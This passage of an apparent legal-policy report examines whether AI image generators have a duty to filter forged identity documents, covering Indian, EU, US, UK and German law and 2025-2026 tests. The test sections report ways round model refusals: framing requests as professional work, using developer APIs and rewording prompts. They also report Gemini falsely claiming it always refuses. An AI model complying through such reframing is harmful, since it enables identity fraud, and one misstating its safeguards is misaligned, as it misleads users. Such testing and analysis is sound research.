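Other objections concern the word "reasonable". Obhan (2026) notes in *India's New Deepfake Regulation* that the rules set no performance benchmarks or acceptable error rates. A company cannot tell whether missing 5% of forged-document requests is good enough, so it has reason to block more than it needs to. Nishith Desai Associates expect the same caution because the rules do not make clear whether a large social platform could lose its protection by accidentally failing to detect something. *That Violates My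 Policies* (2025), by The Future of Free Speech, gives some support to this fear, as the organization's earlier work had found that vague rules often led to undue restrictions on speech.

The duty to filter in advance may also face a constitutional challenge. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), India's Supreme Court read section 79 narrowly to protect free speech. The Week's *From draft to notification* (2026) reports that the decision is usually understood to mean that a company's duties mostly begin when a court or the government tells it to act. Rule 3(3), by contrast, requires a company to act before anyone complains.

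### Europe requires a mark

The EU's AI Act does not require companies to block forged documents. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide image generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. A generator that produces a perfect German passport complies with this rule if the image carries a sound watermark. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give systems already on sale more time. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

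Article 50(2) exempts standard editing that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. Changing one digit in the date of birth on a licence alters very few pixels, but it changes what the licence certifies, so Article 50(2) should still cover the edit.

Two codes of practice accompany the Act. One covers how to mark and label AI content, so it adds detail to Article 50 but creates no duty to refuse requests. The other is for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to makers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The chapter names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company could decide that mass document forgery is also a systemic risk, but the code does not require it to.

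Other European laws apply more broadly when pictures spread in public. WITNESS cites the EU's enforcement action over Grok's sexual images as an attempt to deal with harm at the point of creation. But Grok was part of a large social network, which had its own duties to reduce the risk of illegal content. The case for applying those duties is much weaker when a chatbot returns a forged licence privately to one user.

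### Suing over a weak filter

No U.S. federal statute seems to require image generators to filter out identity documents. A victim would have to persuade a court that a missing or weak filter is a fault under general law, and would face considerable obstacles.

A victim who sues the company behind an image generator for negligence must first show that it owed them a duty of care. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), a man sued banks for carelessly issuing credit cards to an impostor in his name. South Carolina's supreme court held that the banks owed him no duty because he was not their customer, though a federal court in Tennessee let a similar claim proceed in *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007). The company that generated a fake for somebody else has a good argument that it owes nothing to the person named on it, since even a bank that accepts the fake may not. Courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers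 for purely financial losses, which is what a defrauded bank usually suffers.

Product liability has a more promising test for fault. In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a generator with a passport filter is an obvious alternative to one without. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was willing to treat the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design. But product liability generally covers injury and property damage, so the bank's lost money is again the wrong kind of harm.

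Section 230 might block either state-law claim if a court decided that the user had supplied the picture. But in *Bouck*, a case about scam advertisements, a court found it plausible that Meta itself had created the text and images its AI tools chose, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). As Katten stresses, the court was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations to be true, and its decision binds no other court.

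The closest precedent comes from consumer protection law. Neovi, a California company, ran a website called Qchex, where customers could create and send cheques by entering a name and a bank account number. Fraudsters used it to write cheques on other people's accounts. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Neovi, and not only the fraudsters, had caused harm, because it created and delivered cheques without properly checking that the customer controlled the account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not have to prove that Neovi meant to help the fraud.

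The reasoning about Qchex's cheques also applies well to forged driving licences, with two important differences. First, Qchex made only cheques, so checking each customer's authority was an obvious precaution, but it would not be sensible for ChatGPT to require everyone who wants a picture to prove they have a right to it. Second, the FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. That would be harder to show for a forged licence, because the victims would first have to find out which generator made it, whereas Qchex's victims could point to money missing from their accounts.

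In 2024 the FTC proposed a more specific rule that would make it unlawful to supply goods or services with knowledge, or reason to know, that someone will use them for impersonation. "Reason to know" comes close to a duty of care. TechFreedom (2024), a Washington think tank, urged the agency to include a knowledge requirement for intermediaries in any final rule.

British law is no more helpful to a victim. In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), record companies complained about Amstrad selling a twin-deck cassette recorder ideal for copying tapes. The House of Lords held that Amstrad owed them no duty of care to prevent its customers from infringing copyright. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers injury and damage to private property, not fraud losses, and its definition of a product fits software badly. The general ban on unfair commercial practices mainly covers practices that distort a consumer's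 own buying decisions, and the person named on a fake licence has not bought anything.

The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, mostly regulates search engines and services where users share material with each other, but one of its provisions is useful for anyone drafting a duty of care. Under *Part 11 Supplementary and general*, a provider judging whether content is illegal should consider the information reasonably available to it, given its "size and capacity" and whether people or machines make the judgement.

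### Protection in return for filtering

Lawmakers could make the duty more predictable with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company if it meets stated conditions. The term can refer to two quite different kinds of protection.

Lawmakers can promise companies that filtering will not count against them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them. Congress responded with section 230, which among other things protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. India's amendment similarly lets a company keep its section 79 protection when it removes material in compliance with the rules. A provision like these for forged documents could stop prosecutors from using a filter's uncertain scores as proof that the company knew what it was delivering.

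Under this view, a company with good enough safeguards would also not be liable for the forgeries those safeguards miss. Ohio has had a similar rule for data security since 2018. A business that follows a recognised security framework has a defence if hackers steal its data and customers sue it for carelessness. Minnesota's nudification law has no comparable defence, which was one of xAI's complaints.

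An Ohio-style defence for image generators would need a recognised test. The test would have to limit wrongful refusals as well as forgeries that get through, since a company could otherwise pass by refusing to draw any card with a face on it. Testers would also have to change their requests regularly, because a company could train its filter to recognise a fixed set, and repeat the test for each new model. No regulator seems to have adopted such a test for identity documents.

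Small companies could perhaps buy a filter that meets the standard. Allowing them a weaker one, on the model of the British "size and capacity" provision, would be fairer, but forgers would learn which companies' tools to use. Even a weaker requirement would not work for open-weight models, because the user controls any safeguard. A strict duty would therefore amount to a ban on publishing any open-weight model good enough to draw a convincing document, while a duty limited to what is technically feasible would barely restrict those models.

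## When a general-purpose tool becomes a forger's tool

Most countries would need new legislation to impose a duty to filter, but several already punish people who make or keep forgery tools. In the United States, the offence under 18 U.S.C. § 1028(a)(5) covers document-making implements.

This is the first point on which the three views disagree. If the user alone is the forger, an image generator should fall outside the offence because it has so many other uses. If the company makes the document, the offence is hardly needed, since a prosecutor could charge the company with producing the licence itself. On the safeguards view, a generator might be a forger's tool without a filter but not with one. The wording of the statute gives this only limited support.

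An implement is something "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents. The court case that discusses an earlier version of that phrase most fully was about equipment that anyone could buy in a computer shop.

### A computer, a scanner and a printer

In early 1998, Vladimir Cabrera and an accomplice, Joseph Medeiros, were making fake driving licences, birth certificates, Social Security cards and immigration cards in Rhode Island. Cabrera scanned genuine documents, removed the names and photographs, and saved the blanks as templates. He printed these on photographic paper, and Medeiros added new details, trimmed the cards and laminated them. They used Picture It!, a Microsoft program for home users. When Secret Service agents searched Cabrera's flat in June, they found the equipment, the templates and fake documents at various stages of completion.

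Prosecutors charged Cabrera with possessing document-making implements, namely the computer, scanner and printer. At the time, the statute defined an implement as something "specially designed or primarily used" for making identity documents. His lawyer tried to ask a Secret Service agent what people generally use computers for, but the trial judge stopped him because she thought only Cabrera's own use mattered. The jury convicted Cabrera, and Judge Stahl, writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Cabrera* (2000), upheld the conviction, relying on both halves of the definition.

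Cabrera argued that "specially designed" describes kinds of equipment, and that computers, as a kind, are not designed for forgery. Stahl answered that the statute gave no basis for choosing which kind to consider. Cabrera's machine was a computer, but it also belonged to the much smaller class of computers fitted with scanners, printers, editing software and templates of official documents. The court therefore looked at the particular system in Cabrera's flat. The software and, "most tellingly", the templates had turned ordinary hardware into a system that a jury could reasonably consider specially designed for forgery.

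Cabrera also relied on a 1982 report by the House Judiciary Committee, written when Congress was passing section 1028. The committee said it meant to exclude "office photocopying machines, which are designed for more general and legitimate purposes". Stahl accepted that this might protect someone who forged documents on a standard computer with no special hardware or software. But he thought an office photocopier of 1982 probably could not be adapted for a special purpose, while a modern one fitted with forgery software could be. The report also listed "text in a distinctive type face and layout" as a possible implement, and Stahl pointed out that this described Cabrera's templates.

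The prosecutors conceded that they would lose if "primarily used" required them to show that people mainly use computers to make identity documents. Stahl held that the phrase refers to the defendant's own main use. Congress could have written "generally" if it had meant typical use in society, and courts had already applied the definition to things such as scissors, tape and erasers. In *United States v. Morris* (1996), a case under a similar statute, another appeals court had looked at how the defendant used his mobile phone and found that he mainly made calls. There was no evidence that Cabrera used his system for anything except forgery.

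One of Stahl's supporting arguments is weaker. The 1982 report listed specialised paper and ink among things that might be "primarily used" for making documents. Stahl reasoned that people do not generally use such materials for *false* documents, so Congress must have had the individual defendant's use in mind. But the definition also covers tools for making genuine documents, and passport paper is mainly used to make passports, so the example fits Cabrera's reading about as well as the government's.

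Judge Sandra Lynch, one of the three judges, did not join this part of the opinion. She agreed that the system was specially designed for forgery and thought the jury could also have convicted Cabrera on the other ground, but she would have applied a different standard to it. The footnote recording her reservation does not specify that standard. She probably did not accept Cabrera's reading either, because she joined the ruling that other people's use of computers was irrelevant at the trial. The other two judges still made a majority, but a court elsewhere in the country could easily decline to follow them on this point, especially as the conviction did not depend on it.

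The majority's reading also fits poorly with the committee's wish to exclude office photocopiers. If only the defendant's main use matters, a forger who buys one and copies nothing but fake birth certificates has an implement. The committee may have been thinking only of a copier that an office uses for ordinary work. But the Justice Department's *Covered Instruments*, an archived manual for prosecutors, treats the exclusion as covering office photocopiers in general. It adds that people who use one to forge documents, or provide one to somebody else for that purpose, could be guilty of other offences under section 1028.

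### How Congress changed the definition

Congress amended the definition in October 1998, four months after the search of Cabrera's flat. It replaced "specially designed" with "specifically configured" and added electronic devices, hardware and software. "Designed" suggests the maker's purpose, while "configured" also covers changes made by a later owner. Stahl had to apply the old wording, but he wrote that a photocopier "configured with special-purpose hardware or software" could qualify, so his reasoning should also apply to the new wording.

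The law did not yet make clear whether a template counted as an implement if someone simply offered it online. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Phony Identification and Credentials via the Internet* (2002) describes an inquiry into about 60 websites that sold fake documents or the means to make them. The subcommittee thought the law might not cover template files at all. In December 2000, Congress settled the question by adding templates and computer files to the definition of an implement and by making it a transfer when someone selects an implement and puts it online. The transfer rule could apply to someone who publishes an AI model.

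Congress nearly went further. The Congressional Record's *Internet False Identification Prevention Act of 2000* (2000) prints the bill as the Senate passed it and as the House rewrote it. The Senate's version would have made it an offence to knowingly produce or transfer an implement "designed for use in the production of a false identification document". Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the defendant intended anyone to use it.

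The Senate paired this offence with an exception for online services that other people used to commit it. A service would have lost the exception in three situations:

- It conspired with the user.
- It knowingly allowed or aided the activity, and one of its officers, directors, partners or controlling shareholders specifically intended its system to be used that way.
- What it offered consisted "primarily" of prohibited material or activity.

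The House removed both the offence and the exception. Representative Bill McCollum said his amendment addressed concerns from "the intellectual property community", but did not describe them. The exception has no legal force, but it shows how legislators approached a similar problem 26 years ago. It would probably have protected a large general-purpose service unless somebody senior wanted the forgeries, and it would have given a site like OnlyFake no protection.

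Because the House dropped the new offence, prosecutors still have to prove intent. The Ninth Circuit's *Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, a model jury instruction for the western states, lists intent separately from knowing possession of an implement. Prosecutors must also show a connection that brings the case under federal law, such as that the implement was "designed or suited" for making the document. An image generator that can draw a passport is plainly suited to making one, but this matters only if the generator first meets the definition of an implement.

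### What a disclaimer is worth

In 1982, Congress passed section 1738 along with section 1028 to regulate businesses that supplied private identity cards. If a card showed a birth date or age, the business could not knowingly send it by post or across state lines without a disclaimer. The words "NOT A GOVERNMENT DOCUMENT" had to run diagonally across both sides in clear, indelible capitals of at least 12 points. The maximum penalty was originally a year in prison and a $1,000 fine.

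Section 1738 required a disclaimer on private cards. Sellers of fake licences treated it as permission to imitate government cards, which it was not. Robert Sek ran a site that took about $1 million for 21,000 orders in roughly three months, according to law enforcement estimates. He mailed each card in a sealed plastic pouch with the required words in red on both sides, and the customer could take the card out intact. The card itself had a disclaimer in roughly 2-point type where a genuine card might have its small print.

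The subcommittee found no prosecutions specifically under section 1738, and concluded that its main effect had been to make American fake-ID sites look legal. Congress repealed it in the same 2000 Act. A statement in the Congressional Record (2000) describes the repeal as closing a loophole that had let manufacturers escape liability by displaying a disclaimer. Disclaimers probably gave less protection than that suggests. Sek and another seller, Josh Dansereau, both had long disclaimers on their websites. Before the repeal, Secret Service and Texas investigators had searched Sek's home, and Florida police had arrested Dansereau, who later pleaded guilty under state law.

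The subcommittee also overstated the effect of the repeal when it wrote that it was now illegal to "produce, possess, or sell" any document resembling a government one. Under the text on govinfo, possessing a single fake state driving licence is not an offence unless prosecutors can show something more, such as an intent to defraud the United States.

A disclaimer could still be evidence of a seller's intent if the rest of the business were consistent with it, but this was seldom true of the sites the subcommittee studied. Tim Beachum called his product a "novelty" kit but promised fake IDs so real that "you could fool your own mother", and he added a prominent disclaimer only after the subcommittee's staff had contacted him. He also claimed on his site that the customer, not the seller, produced the fraudulent document, an early version of the argument that the user alone is the forger.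 Of the about 22 search keywords Dansereau chose to attract visitors, 12 contained "fake" or a similar word and none contained "novelty".

Keywords also mattered in a civil case the FTC brought in December 2000 against Jeremy Martinez, who sold 45 days' access to licence templates for $29.99. The hidden tags on his site included "illegal id" and "forging documents". The agency alleged that his templates had no legitimate use and that he had given others the "means and instrumentalities" to break the law. According to the FTC, he settled without admitting a violation, gave up $20,000 and accepted a ban on selling such templates. The FTC could not say that a public image generator has no legitimate use, so it would need another argument against a company that offers one.

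FI Magazine reports that in later cases about fake payslips and other documents, the FTC complained that the sellers' sites mentioned "novelty" and "entertainment" but the documents themselves did not say they were fake. Only the customer, who already knows the document is fake, sees a warning on a website, whereas the bank sees a mark on the document. If an image generator prints "SPECIMEN" in large letters across a licence, the picture may no longer count as a false identification document. A faint mark in a corner that the user can crop out would be more like Sek's pouch.

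### Britain and Germany

British law has one offence for tools made for forging identity documents and broader offences for anything that someone uses for fraud. Section 5 of the Identity Documents Act 2010 covers equipment and materials "specially designed or adapted" for making false identity documents. The Act's word for equipment is "apparatus", which includes the software that runs on it. Cabrera's templates would easily qualify, and a court could say that they had adapted his computer too. But the Act has no equivalent of "primarily used", so section 5 does not cover a plain scanner merely because its owner forges passports with it.

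The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, fills much of that gap. Section 6 makes it an offence to possess any article for use in fraud, even an ordinary laptop. Section 7 makes it an offence to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. An article can be a program or electronic data. The government's explanatory notes to the Act give computer templates for blank utility bills as an example, and OnlyFake's seller once sold templates of that kind.

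Section 275 of the German Criminal Code covers plates, moulds, negatives and "similar devices" that are by their nature suited to forging official identity documents, as well as imitation security paper and blank forms. German lawyers usually read "by their nature" to exclude ordinary equipment such as copiers. Unlike section 149, the matching provision on counterfeit money, section 275 does not mention computer programs. A prosecutor could argue that forgery software is a similar device. The defence could reply that the legislature would have named software if it had meant to include it, and that German courts may not extend a criminal law by analogy.

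| Provision | What counts as a tool | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, § 1028(a)(5) | Anything specifically configured or primarily used for making identity documents | Intent that someone will use it to make a false document | 15 years |
| UK, Identity Documents Act, section 5 | Anything specially designed or adapted for making false identity documents | Knowledge of that, and intent that someone will make a false document and someone will use it to establish a person's details | 10 years |
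| UK, Fraud Act, section 7 | Any article, including data | Knowledge that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intent that someone will use it for fraud | 10 years |
| Germany, section 275 | Devices suited by their nature to forging identity documents, imitation security paper, blank forms | Intent, which in German law usually includes accepting a possible result | 2 years, or 5 for a business or gang |

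The differences in intent matter most to people with an innocent reason for making realistic documents. A props designer who has templates for film passports does not intend anyone to use them to prove identity, so he does not commit the offence in section 5 of the British Act. He could still be liable under section 6, which punishes possessing such tools without a reasonable excuse, unless filmmaking counts as one. The American statute requires only an intent to make the false document, so, read literally, it could cover him.

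### Five tools

The table below gives the probable result for five tools under these laws. It covers only whether each one is a forger's tool. The state of mind of the person who has or supplies it is a separate question, except under the Fraud Act, where the supplier's intention can be enough to bring an ordinary article within the law.

| Tool | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
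| Office photocopier | No, unless a forger adds special software or perhaps uses it mainly for fakes | Only if someone has or supplies it for fraud | No |
| Public image generator with a filter | No | No | No |
| The same generator without a filter | Probably not, unless forgery becomes its main use | Not unless the company intends fraud | Probably not |
| Open-weight model tuned on identity cards and posted online | Probably | Probably | Uncertain, because section 275 does not name software |
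| A site like OnlyFake | Yes | Yes | Uncertain for the software; its templates may count as blank forms |

A photocopier comes with no templates, and its seller advertises it for office work. Whether it counts as a forger's tool therefore depends on what a particular owner adds to it or does with it. Many colour copiers have a kind of filter that recognises a pattern on banknotes and blocks copying. Lacking that filter does not make a copier a counterfeiter's tool, because leaving it out does not configure the machine for counterfeiting. A sticker telling staff not to copy passports would not affect whether the copier meets the definition either.

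An image generator is harder to classify because it can reproduce the layout and typefaces of a California licence without the user supplying them. A prosecutor might argue that the model therefore contains something equivalent to Cabrera's templates. But Cabrera had made separate files for forgery, whereas a model's numbers produce birthday cards and pictures of cats as well as licences. It would be hard to call such a model "specifically configured" for identity documents, and harder still if the company has added software to stop it drawing them. The small share of requests that are for forgeries also weighs against that description. In the earlier invented example, 200 requests in a million were for forgeries, and the filter let ten through.

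*Cabrera* is more useful against the user. Suppose someone keeps a folder on his laptop with a carefully tested prompt, pictures of real licences for the generator to imitate and a list of names. The folder resembles Cabrera's templates, and if he uses the laptop for little else, both halves of the definition may cover it. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who built a licence-making app on OpenAI's API, because the developer would have configured a general-purpose product for forgery, much as Cabrera did with Microsoft's program. OpenAI would be in Microsoft's position unless it knew about the app and wanted it to succeed.

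A user can also ask for a licence with no name or face. If the generator draws one, the picture is a template, and so probably a document-making implement. A filter that detects only finished licences would miss it.

Removing a generator's filter adds no template, menu or button for making licences, so removal alone should not make the generator "specifically configured" for them. The company's reason for removing the filter could be evidence of intent. Removing it because customers who wanted fake licences were leaving would look much worse than never having built one.

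A service without a filter could, over time, become "primarily used" for forgery, because forgers who are refused elsewhere have a reason to move to it. Suppose a small service handles 1,000 requests a week, five of them for forgeries, and then receives another 2,000 forgery requests a week from people whom larger services turned away. Forgeries would make up 2,005 of its 3,000 weekly requests, or about two-thirds, although the company had changed nothing.

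A court would then have to decide whether customers' use counts as the company's. Stahl did not have to decide this, because Cabrera owned the equipment and used it himself. The statute also does not specify whether to count requests, customers or income. Even if the service became an implement, prosecutors would have to prove that the company intended the forgeries, and continuing to run the service after seeing the figures might not prove intent. The tool offence comes closest to the safeguards view here, because a filter keeps forgery from becoming a large part of the business, which unenforced terms of use would not do.

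Anyone with a suitable computer can further train a general open-weight model on a few hundred pictures of identity cards and post the result online. This extra training, called fine-tuning, serves the same purpose as the templates in Cabrera's system. The person who fine-tunes the model, not the company that released the original, has configured it for identity documents. Posting the tuned model online also looks like a transfer of an implement.

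What the poster published with the model would be evidence of his intent. Sample pictures of licences on a kitchen table, advice on passing identity checks, or a title promising "verified" accounts would suggest that he wanted people to commit fraud. But companies that detect forgeries also need realistic fakes to train their software, and a researcher who published a model for that purpose would lack the intent that section 5 of the British Act requires. American law is stricter, because a realistic practice forgery is still a false identification document, and section 1028's exemption for investigative and protective work covers only government agencies. A prosecution seems unlikely, but the researcher would be relying on the prosecutor's discretion.

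A filter in the accompanying software would do little to help the person who posted the model, since users can delete it. He would have a better case if he trained the model only on cards marked "SPECIMEN", so that it tended to reproduce the mark, although more training could undo that too. A "research use only" notice would help if the files and instructions were consistent with it. Taking the model down might not help much in Germany. Under section 275, a person escapes punishment by voluntarily giving up the forgery, averting the danger that others will carry it on, and destroying or surrendering the tools, but someone who has posted a model cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

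OnlyFake's templates, menu, marketing and alleged advice to a customer all indicated that the site was dedicated to forging documents. 404 Media quoted an announcement that "the era of rendering documents using Photoshop is coming to an end". A filter that blocked forged documents would have left the site with nothing to sell, and the site's disclaimer contradicted the rest of its business.

Nazarenko told Cox that the scale of the project had grown faster than his understanding of its consequences. That may have been relevant to his sentence, but it would not be a defence to the tool offence. The offence requires intent that someone will make a false document, but not an understanding of what customers will do with it.

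The best argument left to such a site in the United States is that a picture is not a "document". The Justice Department's archived manual describes an identification document as something tangible, and OnlyFake sold only pictures. But the manual's definition predates the 1998 and 2000 amendments, so it is poor authority on digital forgeries. A prosecutor could also charge the false seals and holograms in the pictures as authentication features. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Barrogo* (2023), a case about the PIN for a benefits card, that such a feature need not be physical.

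## How often image generators refuse in tests

The three views also differ on how well a filter has to work. A filter that often fails may be enough to show good faith if its developer sincerely meant it to work, but one that hardly ever stops a forged-document request would not meet a duty to have reasonable safeguards. Most of the journalists, academics and companies that tested image generators in 2025 and 2026 got at least some of the fakes they asked for.

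### The June 2026 audit

The largest test devoted to identity documents seems to be the one in AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release dated 2 June. The company tried 16 models from 14 vendors, through consumer apps and developer interfaces, using requests that people had been posting on X since 29 April. Of 75 attempts, 69 (92%) produced a fake driving licence, passport or national identity card.

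The title describes that figure as a share of models, but it is a share of attempts. All 16 models produced a fake when the testers presented the request as professional work, such as a compliance review. AI or Not also carelessly claims to have covered the 16 most populous American states, but it lists 17 and leaves out Ohio, the seventh largest.

If the 75 attempts were independent, the results would be consistent with a true success rate between about 84% and 96%. The real uncertainty is wider because the testers used the same families of requests on every model, so the attempts were not independent. The audit is also weak evidence about any single product, since each model received fewer than five attempts on average. For example, AI or Not saw no refusals from Grok, but a model that refused 45% of requests would still comply with five in a row about 5% of the time.

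According to AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs*, a blog post about the audit, the company's testers graded each result as high-fidelity, low-fidelity or declined, and counted the first two as successes. Only five models produced high-fidelity documents: Google's Gemini and Imagen 4 Ultra, ChatGPT with Images 2.0, xAI's Grok, and Recraft v4, from a smaller company. The other eleven drew documents with visible faults such as wrong fonts and garbled fine print. The 92% therefore measures how rarely the models refused rather than how often a forger would have got something useful.

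Neither the press release nor the blog post gives separate results for plain requests and those that the testers presented as professional work, though the success rates could be very different. For example, if 60 of the 75 attempts were presented as professional work and all of them succeeded, only 9 of the 15 plain requests would have succeeded.

AI or Not sells software that detects AI-generated images, so it gains if banks believe that fakes are easy to make and that its product catches them. It reports that its detector caught every fake in the audit. A detector that labelled every picture as AI-made would do equally well, so the score means little without a test on photographs of real documents. Journalists with nothing to sell to banks got similar pictures, so the firm's interest gives more reason to distrust how it presents the results than to distrust the pictures themselves.

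The earlier examples assumed a moderate filter that catches 95% of forged-document requests. A weak filter that caught only 8%, the audit's refusal rate, would stop 16 of the 200 forgeries in those examples instead of 190. On the invented prices used for Learned Hand's formula, it would prevent $3,200 of fraud and cost $1,000 to run, so it would still be worth running. But the moderate filter would prevent another $34,800 of fraud at the same running cost, with only $100 in false alarms. A company that could have installed the moderate filter would have trouble arguing that the weak one was reasonable.

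### Apps and developer interfaces

The ChatGPT and Recraft consumer apps refused to make fake identity documents for children, citing safety. Both models produced the documents when AI or Not sent the same requests through a developer interface. Gemini, Grok and Imagen 4 Ultra produced them in their consumer versions as well.

A likely cause is that a request sent straight to the image model skips the chat model, which refuses some requests in an app. AI or Not concludes that the companies had put their safeguards in the interface rather than the model. According to its blog post, the testers reached the models through Fal, a platform that gives developers access to other companies' generators. OpenAI lets developers choose a less restrictive moderation setting, and AI or Not does not specify which setting applied, so the result could reflect OpenAI's default, Fal's choice or both.

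The gap matters because a forger who wants a thousand licences would rather write a short program than type a thousand messages. It also weakens one defence a company might offer under a duty of care, since a company whose app recognises and refuses a request can hardly argue that software couldn't have been built to recognise it. The company could argue that some developers, such as identity-checking firms, need realistic fakes, but that would justify an exception for vetted customers, not a lower standard for everyone.

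AI or Not notified the vendors on 18 May, two weeks before it published, so even the smaller ones have now had a warning.

### From the passport replica to Images 2.6

ChatGPT has the longest public record of refusing and then failing to refuse. In April 2025, Musielak used GPT-4o's image generator to make a replica of his own passport in five minutes. *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport* (Paganini, 2025) repeats a report that the replica passed basic checks of the kind used at the financial apps Revolut and Binance. But in the post Paganini quotes, Musielak claimed only that most automated checks would "likely accept" it. Musielak also had a financial interest in the matter, since his venture fund had invested in Authologic, a digital-identity company he recommended.

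The generator was already refusing some requests around that time. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* reports that the generator would not make a New Jersey driving licence. But Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025) describes a test on 1 April in which it made fake receipts, job offers and cryptocurrency advertisements.

The refusals described earlier and the "sample" marks on some documents began within hours of Musielak's post, according to Paganini. That month, the security company Cato Networks published research in which ChatGPT forged a passport, but it is unclear whether Cato ran its test before or after the change.

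ChatGPT still showed signs of the stricter behaviour in September 2025. Genians, a South Korean security company, was investigating a fake military identity card that North Korean hackers had used in an attack. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT initially refused when the company's researchers tried to get it to make a similar card.

The refusals did not hold when OpenAI released a better generator, Images 2.0, in April 2026. About a week later, The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) described how its reporter made more than 100 fraudulent images "with little effort", including fake IDs, passports and opioid prescriptions. One was a driving licence that ChatGPT produced by editing a sample from the website of Washington, D.C.'s motor vehicle department. The article gives no success rate because it does not count the refusals. OpenAI told the magazine that it aims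 to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while enforcing its policies.

In August, ChatGPT was stricter with a TechRadar reporter. In *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, it refused outright to make a driving licence, even as a joke. It spent several minutes on a PhD certificate before blocking it, which suggests that a check on the finished picture caught what earlier checks had missed. It made a fake café receipt after a small change of wording. OpenAI may have tightened its rules after the spring's bad publicity, but the reporter asked for a licence only once, and even a filter that fails most of the time would refuse some requests. The request also differed from that of The Atlantic's reporter, who edited a sample instead of asking for a new licence.

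No one outside OpenAI seems to have published a test of whether Images 2.5, from September, or the current Images 2.6 will produce forged documents. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6. The record up to August gives little reason to assume that a restriction on one version will remain in the next, particularly as each new version draws better documents.

### One sample card, four chatbots

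Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking outlet, made the most useful comparison between products. According to Abrar's *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, by early June 2026 the outlet's staff had given ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same sample Bangladeshi identity card and the same stock photograph. They asked each chatbot to change the card step by step until it belonged to an invented man called Anik Ahmed.

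Gemini made every change without a warning, but the pictures carried a visible Gemini mark. Grok also complied, but it stretched the photograph and drew the man with folded arms. ChatGPT replaced the photograph and refused to change the names or the signature, but it later changed the names while carrying out a request for a new card number. Claude warned repeatedly that forgery was illegal, but it covered the old text with white boxes and typed new text on top. It also refused to change the signature.

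The chatbots' behaviour also varied with the card. When Dismislab tried a Malaysian card with the prime minister's name and an Arizona card with Donald Trump's, Claude refused both. ChatGPT put the prime minister's photograph on the Malaysian card but refused to change its text. The famous names may have triggered rules about public figures, or the chatbots may be better at recognising American and Malaysian cards than Bangladeshi ones. The second explanation would be more worrying, because a filter that works on Arizona licences could do very well in an American test but protect very few people elsewhere.

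Dismislab afterwards asked Gemini whether it would make a fake identity card. Gemini replied, incorrectly, that the model would "always refuse", which suggests that a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is unreliable.

These results also bear on whether the companies acted in good faith. OpenAI could cite ChatGPT's erratic refusals as evidence that it was trying to stop forgeries. Google and xAI would have less evidence to cite, since neither product's responses in this test showed any caution about identity cards. A handful of conversations cannot show that Google and xAI had no relevant filter, and both companies' rules prohibit fraud. But a court that accepts a filter as evidence of good faith may also want evidence that the filter has some effect.

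### Larger tests of harmful pictures

Academic tests use many more requests, but they mix forged documents with other dangers. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 generators on 669 requests for pictures that are harmful because of how people can use them. Identity and credential forgery is one of its ten subjects, which also include medical misinformation and financial fraud. Five people reviewed each request, and at least four had to agree that it had a clear harmful purpose.

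The generators refused about 2.5% of the requests on average. GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, refused the most requests, at 36 out of 669. Grok's generator refused seven, and one of Alibaba's refused three.

These totals cover all ten subjects, so a generator could have refused forgeries more often than the average suggests. But if forgery accounted for a tenth of the requests, about 67, GPT Image 2 would still have drawn nearly half of the forged documents even if all 36 of its refusals were for forgeries. Zhu and colleagues had software write the requests with placeholders for sensitive details such as usable credentials, which may have made some requests look less dangerous and lowered the refusal rate.

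OpenAI reported a much lower miss rate for wrongdoing on Images 2.0, under 3%, even though its filters blocked only 9.8% of the prompts in that category. That is fairly close to the 5.4% that Zhu and colleagues measured. OpenAI classed the pictures from another 87.8% of the prompts as safe. The three AI models that Zhu and colleagues used as judges gave about 95% of GPT Image 2's pictures more than 4 out of 5 for fulfilling the harmful purpose.

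The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI tested its full set of safeguards, which can turn a dangerous request into a harmless picture. But much of the gap probably comes from the definition of a harmful picture. OpenAI grades against its own policy, and its public rules do not mention identity documents. A company that writes the definition and runs the test can report a very low miss rate while refusing very little, so a regulator that wanted to enforce a duty of care would need its own definition.

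The table sets out who ran each test and what they counted.

| Test | Date | Systems and attempts | What counted as a success for the user | Tester's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musielak | April 2025 | GPT-4o, one published passport | A convincing replica | His fund had invested in an identity company |
| The Atlantic | April 2026 | Mainly Images 2.0, more than 100 fakes, refusals not counted | A fraudulent image of any kind | A news story |
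| AI or Not | June 2026 | 16 models, 75 attempts | Any picture of an identity document | Sells a detector |
| Abrar | By June 2026 | Four chatbots, three sample cards | An altered card | A news story |
| TechRadar | August 2026 | ChatGPT, one request for a licence | A picture of the licence | A news story |
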